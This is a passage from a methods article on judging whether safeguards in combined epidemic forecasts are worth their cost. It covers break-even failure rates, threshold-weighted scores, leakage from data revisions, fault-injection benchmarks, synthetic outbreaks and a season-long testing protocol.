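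The components in the other two datasets probably also had little lasting bias to correct, since similar errors can't fully explain the small gains there. An intercept can remove a bias that every component shares, even if their forecasts are identical. In the test with subsets of the French components, the corrections helped most with a single component, lowering the error by 568 MW on average.

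The French result is also hard to transfer to weekly epidemic forecasts. Lockdown lowered demand for weeks, and each error was known by the next day. The memory that worked best during lockdown was 44 observations, which in weekly data would be 44 weeks, longer than an influenza season. Each regression also has eight coefficients, while a season gives about 30 national scores at each horizon. A single intercept correction, competing with the uncorrected forecast, needs much less data.

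## Testing whether a safeguard is worth its cost

A safeguard works like insurance. It costs some accuracy in every calm week and pays out when a component fails. If it adds $c$ points of error in a calm week and removes $s$ points in a failure week, it lowers the average error when the share of failure weeks, $p$, is large enough:

$$p > \frac{c}{c+s} .$$

With a cost of 2 and a saving of 60, the break-even share is 2/62, or about 3 percent, which is roughly one week in a 30-week influenza season. The same calculation, with a cost of 0.08 and a saving of about 16, gives the earlier estimate that a cap of 0.3 is worthwhile if failures affect more than one forecast in 200.

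The share of failure weeks is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. If a team's record contains 2 failure weeks in 60, or 3.3 percent, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 12 percent even if the weeks were independent. Failures tend to come in runs, which makes the range wider. Whether the safeguard is worthwhile also depends on how harmful the user considers errors in failure weeks compared with calm ones. A hospital that considers a point of error in a failure week three times as harmful as one in a calm week would count the saving as 180, which lowers the break-even share to about 1 percent.

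### Why the average error is not enough

Suppose a combination has an error of 10 in calm weeks and 100 in failure weeks, and the safeguard raises the calm-week error to 12 but lowers the failure-week error to 40. The table shows the result for a year of weekly forecasts.

| Failure weeks | Average error without safeguard | Average error with safeguard | Worst week without safeguard | Worst week with safeguard |
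|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 10 | 12 |
| 1 | 11.7 | 12.5 | 100 | 40 |
| 2 | 13.5 | 13.1 | 100 | 40 |
| 4 | 16.9 | 14.2 | 100 | 40 |

With two failure weeks, the safeguard cuts the worst error by 60 percent, but the averages differ by only 3 percent. In their 2021 article, Ray and colleagues argue that an ensemble that does well on average but occasionally fails dramatically could erode public trust if it fails at important times. Test results should therefore include errors in the worst weeks and the weeks around peaks, as well as the mean. Prediction intervals need the same checks because they can contain the outcome often enough on average while missing it in the weeks that matter most.

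### The forecaster's dilemma

Scores for the weeks around peaks can mislead too, because nobody knows that a week is a peak until later. A model that always forecasts a fall would do well in a comparison limited to the weeks just after a peak. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the general problem that always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy if people judge forecasters only after disasters.

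They demonstrated it with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger random part. The "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part. The "unconditional" forecaster knows only the long-run distribution of outcomes. The "extremist" always adds 2.5 to the perfect forecast, a shift of 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes. The table gives the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better.

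| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes only | All outcomes, score weighted towards high values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

On the highest 5 percent of outcomes, the extremist's forecasts miss by less than the perfect forecasts do. These outcomes average about 2.1, mostly because the random part happened to be large, while the perfect forecasts for them average about 0.7 and the extremist's about 3.2. The effect disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, so it should matter more for forecasts four weeks ahead than for those one week ahead.

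The last column uses a proper alternative, the threshold-weighted CRPS:

$$\int w(z)\,\big(F(z)-\mathbb{1}(y\le z)\big)^2\,dz .$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome will be $z$ or less, $y$ is the outcome, and $w(z)$ is 1 above a chosen threshold and 0 below it. The weight applies to levels of the quantity being forecast, so the score includes every week, even those when a predicted surge didn't happen.

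An example with one threshold shows why this works. Suppose admissions exceed 1,500 in one week out of 20. One forecaster gives a 5 percent chance of this every week, and another gives 90 percent. In the surge week, their squared errors are 0.90 and 0.01, so the second forecaster looks far better. Over all 20 weeks, the first forecaster's squared errors total 0.95 and the second's total 15.4.

*Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) provides similar scores for point forecasts. To score a median, the scorer can raise any forecast or outcome below the threshold to the threshold, then take the absolute error. With a threshold of 1,500, a forecast of 1,300 scores 500 in a week with 2,000 patients, and a forecast of 2,000 scores 500 in a week with 1,000 patients. If the forecast and outcome are both below 1,500, the score is zero. Doing the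 same at every quantile gives a version of the WIS that emphasises surges.

Weighting a score does not add evidence about rare events. In the table, the threshold-weighted score barely separates the perfect forecaster from the unconditional one. In further simulations, Lerch and colleagues found that significance tests based on weighted scores generally did no better than tests based on ordinary ones. Tuning a safeguard on the weighted score alone could also make it perform worse in ordinary weeks. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) describes this trade-off in model training and uses a mixture of weighted and unweighted scores.

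A team can also safely group weeks by what forecasters knew at the time. For example, it can compare methods on all weeks in which growth had just slowed, whether or not a peak followed.

### Data as they stood at the time

A fair replay of past seasons sets the weights using only the data available on each forecast date and scores the forecasts against the final data. Revisions can reverse the ranking of two components. In the earlier example, the forecast of 750 scored better against the first count, but the forecast of 1,000 scored better against the revised count. Ray and colleagues warn that an ensemble trained on revised data can therefore have a substantial advantage it would not have had in real time.

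*Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) measured how large such an advantage can be. Aygün and colleagues had reported in *Nature* that ERA, a Google system in which language models write forecasting software, beat the CDC's ensemble by 11 percent on COVID-19 admissions in 2024–25. But ERA's forecasts used the final data, while the ensemble's components had only the provisional counts. Bracher and Funk grouped the 1,430 combinations of state and week by how much the latest count available at the time was later revised.

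| Later change in the last count | Share of state-weeks | ERA's WIS relative to the CDC ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

Where revisions hardly changed the count, the two were equally accurate. Just nine state-weeks with very large revisions accounted for 20 percent of the reported gain. A revised version of the system later ranked first for all three diseases in real-time competition during the 2025–26 season, so the method was strong, but the retrospective test could not measure its advantage. Many of the gains reported for safeguards are smaller than 11 percent, so testing on final data, as Karami and colleagues did when they compared bandit rules, could create or hide a gain of that size.

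The distortion may be worst around turning points. In *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), real-time estimates of hospitalisations differed most from the end-of-season estimates near the peaks, where they suggested that activity was still rising. A replay on final data would give the combiner evidence of the turn that was not available at the time.

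### Rules chosen in advance, and how few surges there are

A test is unfair if researchers choose the rule after seeing the results, even if they use the right data. Suppose six versions of a safeguard are equally good, and chance moves each measured gain by about 2 percent in either direction. If these errors are independent, the best of the six will look about 2.5 percent better than it is, on average. The US Hub avoided this problem for its main methods by fixing them before the Delta wave, but it chose its weight cap afterward.

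Even a rule chosen in advance gets few real tests. If $n$ regions' results have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, they carry as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent regions. For 50 states and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two, so three national waves supply around six independent tests instead of 150. If the states moved in perfect step, there would be only three, and a worthless safeguard that helps or harms at random would help in all three waves one time in eight.

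### Injecting faults on purpose

Because real failures are rare, researchers also create them. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) corrupted the input data of forecasting models in eight ways, including a reading stuck at its last value, a spike, a slow drift and a gap. They left the outcomes unchanged, so any increase in error came from the fault. They report the error on clean data, the error under the worst fault and the ratio of the second to the first, because a model that is always inaccurate can have a low ratio. On data from 862 road sensors, the model with the lowest clean error had the second-highest ratio of the seven tested, and another model had a lower worst-fault error.

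*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reversal among 21 models. TimesFM, a large pretrained model, had the second-lowest squared error on clean data, at 0.52, but faults raised its average error to 163. The LSTM, an older type of neural network, ranked 14th on clean data, but its error rose only from 0.73 to 0.78. The harshest faults included a false change of trend in the input that the outcome did not follow, so the test penalised models for relying on the latest data. This closely resembles Ohio's spike in reported deaths, but a safeguard tuned only on such cases would ignore real surges.

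Both studies tested single models. To test a combination, a team can alter one component's archived forecasts and rerun the weighting with and without the safeguard, much as Siegl and colleagues simulated sensor faults for their biomass estimate. The first three cases below measure how well the safeguard protects the combined forecast, and the fourth measures how much of a correct warning it suppresses.

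| Case | Change to the component's archived forecasts |
|---|---|
| Frozen input | Reissue the forecasts from the week the data froze, for several weeks |
| Tenfold error | Multiply every quantile by ten for one to four weeks |
| Missed turn | Continue the earlier growth through a real peak |
| Correct lone surge | Centre the forecasts on the true outcomes at the start of a wave |

The team should inject each fault into the component with the most weight, since a fault in a low-weight component tests little. They should repeat each test in quiet weeks, during growth and at peaks. These experiments estimate the saving in the break-even calculation, but not how often failures happen. Windmann and colleagues make the same point about their own benchmark and recommend checking its results against recorded faults from the system in question.

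### Training on synthetic outbreaks

Simulated epidemics can provide many more surges than the historical record. The Ebola Forecasting Challenge used them because the West African epidemic had ended in most places by the time the organisers set up the challenge in June 2015, according to *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*. According to *Ensemble bootstrap methodology for forecasting dynamic growth processes using differential equations*, one of the challenge's four scenarios included a temporary fall in cases, which tests whether a method mistakes a pause for a peak.

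Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026), in *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, learned the ensemble weights from simulations. Their simulator followed one million people through 324 outbreaks, which differed in how the disease progressed and in how people's movement changed, including sudden lockdowns. Fourteen models forecast hospital numbers 7 and 14 days ahead. The researchers trained the ensembles on about half of the outbreaks and tested them on the rest.

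The new adaptive ensemble chooses and weights its models according to the current reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. For each of five ranges of this number, it uses the five models that ranked best in training and gives the better-ranked ones more weight. On the synthetic test outbreaks, it had the best average WIS rank, just ahead of the equally weighted median, but the median was better when transmission was high.

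The researchers then applied the weights, unchanged, to 2020 COVID-19 hospital data for Sweden, France, the Czech Republic, Belgium and the US, refitting only the component models. In the table, ranks run from 0 (the best possible) to 1 (the worst).

| Method | WIS rank, 7 days | WIS rank, 14 days | Percentage error, 7 days | Percentage error, 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted median | 0.11 | 0.10 | 14% | 27% |
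| Adaptive ensemble | 0.19 | 0.24 | 15% | 56% |
| Weights that minimise WIS | 0.20 | 0.20 | 16% | 41% |
| Simple average | 0.69 | 0.64 | 22% | 145% |
| Average of the last seven days | 0.51 | 0.46 | 26% | 38% |

The synthetic weights partly transferred. Both trained ensembles in the table had better WIS ranks than every single model, but neither beat the median, which needs no training. The adaptive ensemble still beat the median in 40 percent of the 14-day forecasts, though its errors at that horizon were about twice as large on average. The percentage errors exclude each method's worst 5 percent of forecasts, so the table may omit the failures that a safeguard is meant to prevent. Five countries in one year also provide few independent tests.

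The simulated data had no reporting delays or errors, which probably favoured the adaptive ensemble. Its accuracy dropped quickly when the researchers trained it on fewer than roughly 50 outbreaks, about 15 percent of the total. No health agency has records of 50 outbreaks of one disease, so such weights may have to come from simulations, and a team would have to check them against real data before relying on them.

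### A protocol for a forecasting team

1. Before the season, write down the safeguard, its settings, the fallback forecast and the scores that will decide the matter.
2. Save every component forecast and every version of the data each week, including forecasts that the safeguard removes.
3. Replay past seasons with the data available on each date, with and without the safeguard. The difference in calm weeks is its cost.
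4. Inject the four cases above to estimate the saving and the price of suppressing a correct warning.
5. Calculate the break-even share and compare it with the plausible range for the share of failure weeks. If it falls inside that range, the record can't settle the question, and the people who use the forecasts should decide how much a large miss matters to them.
6. Run the safeguard for a season alongside the published forecast. Report the mean WIS, the worst weeks, the weeks around turning points and a threshold-weighted score.
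7. Change the settings only between seasons, and treat a changed rule as an untested one.
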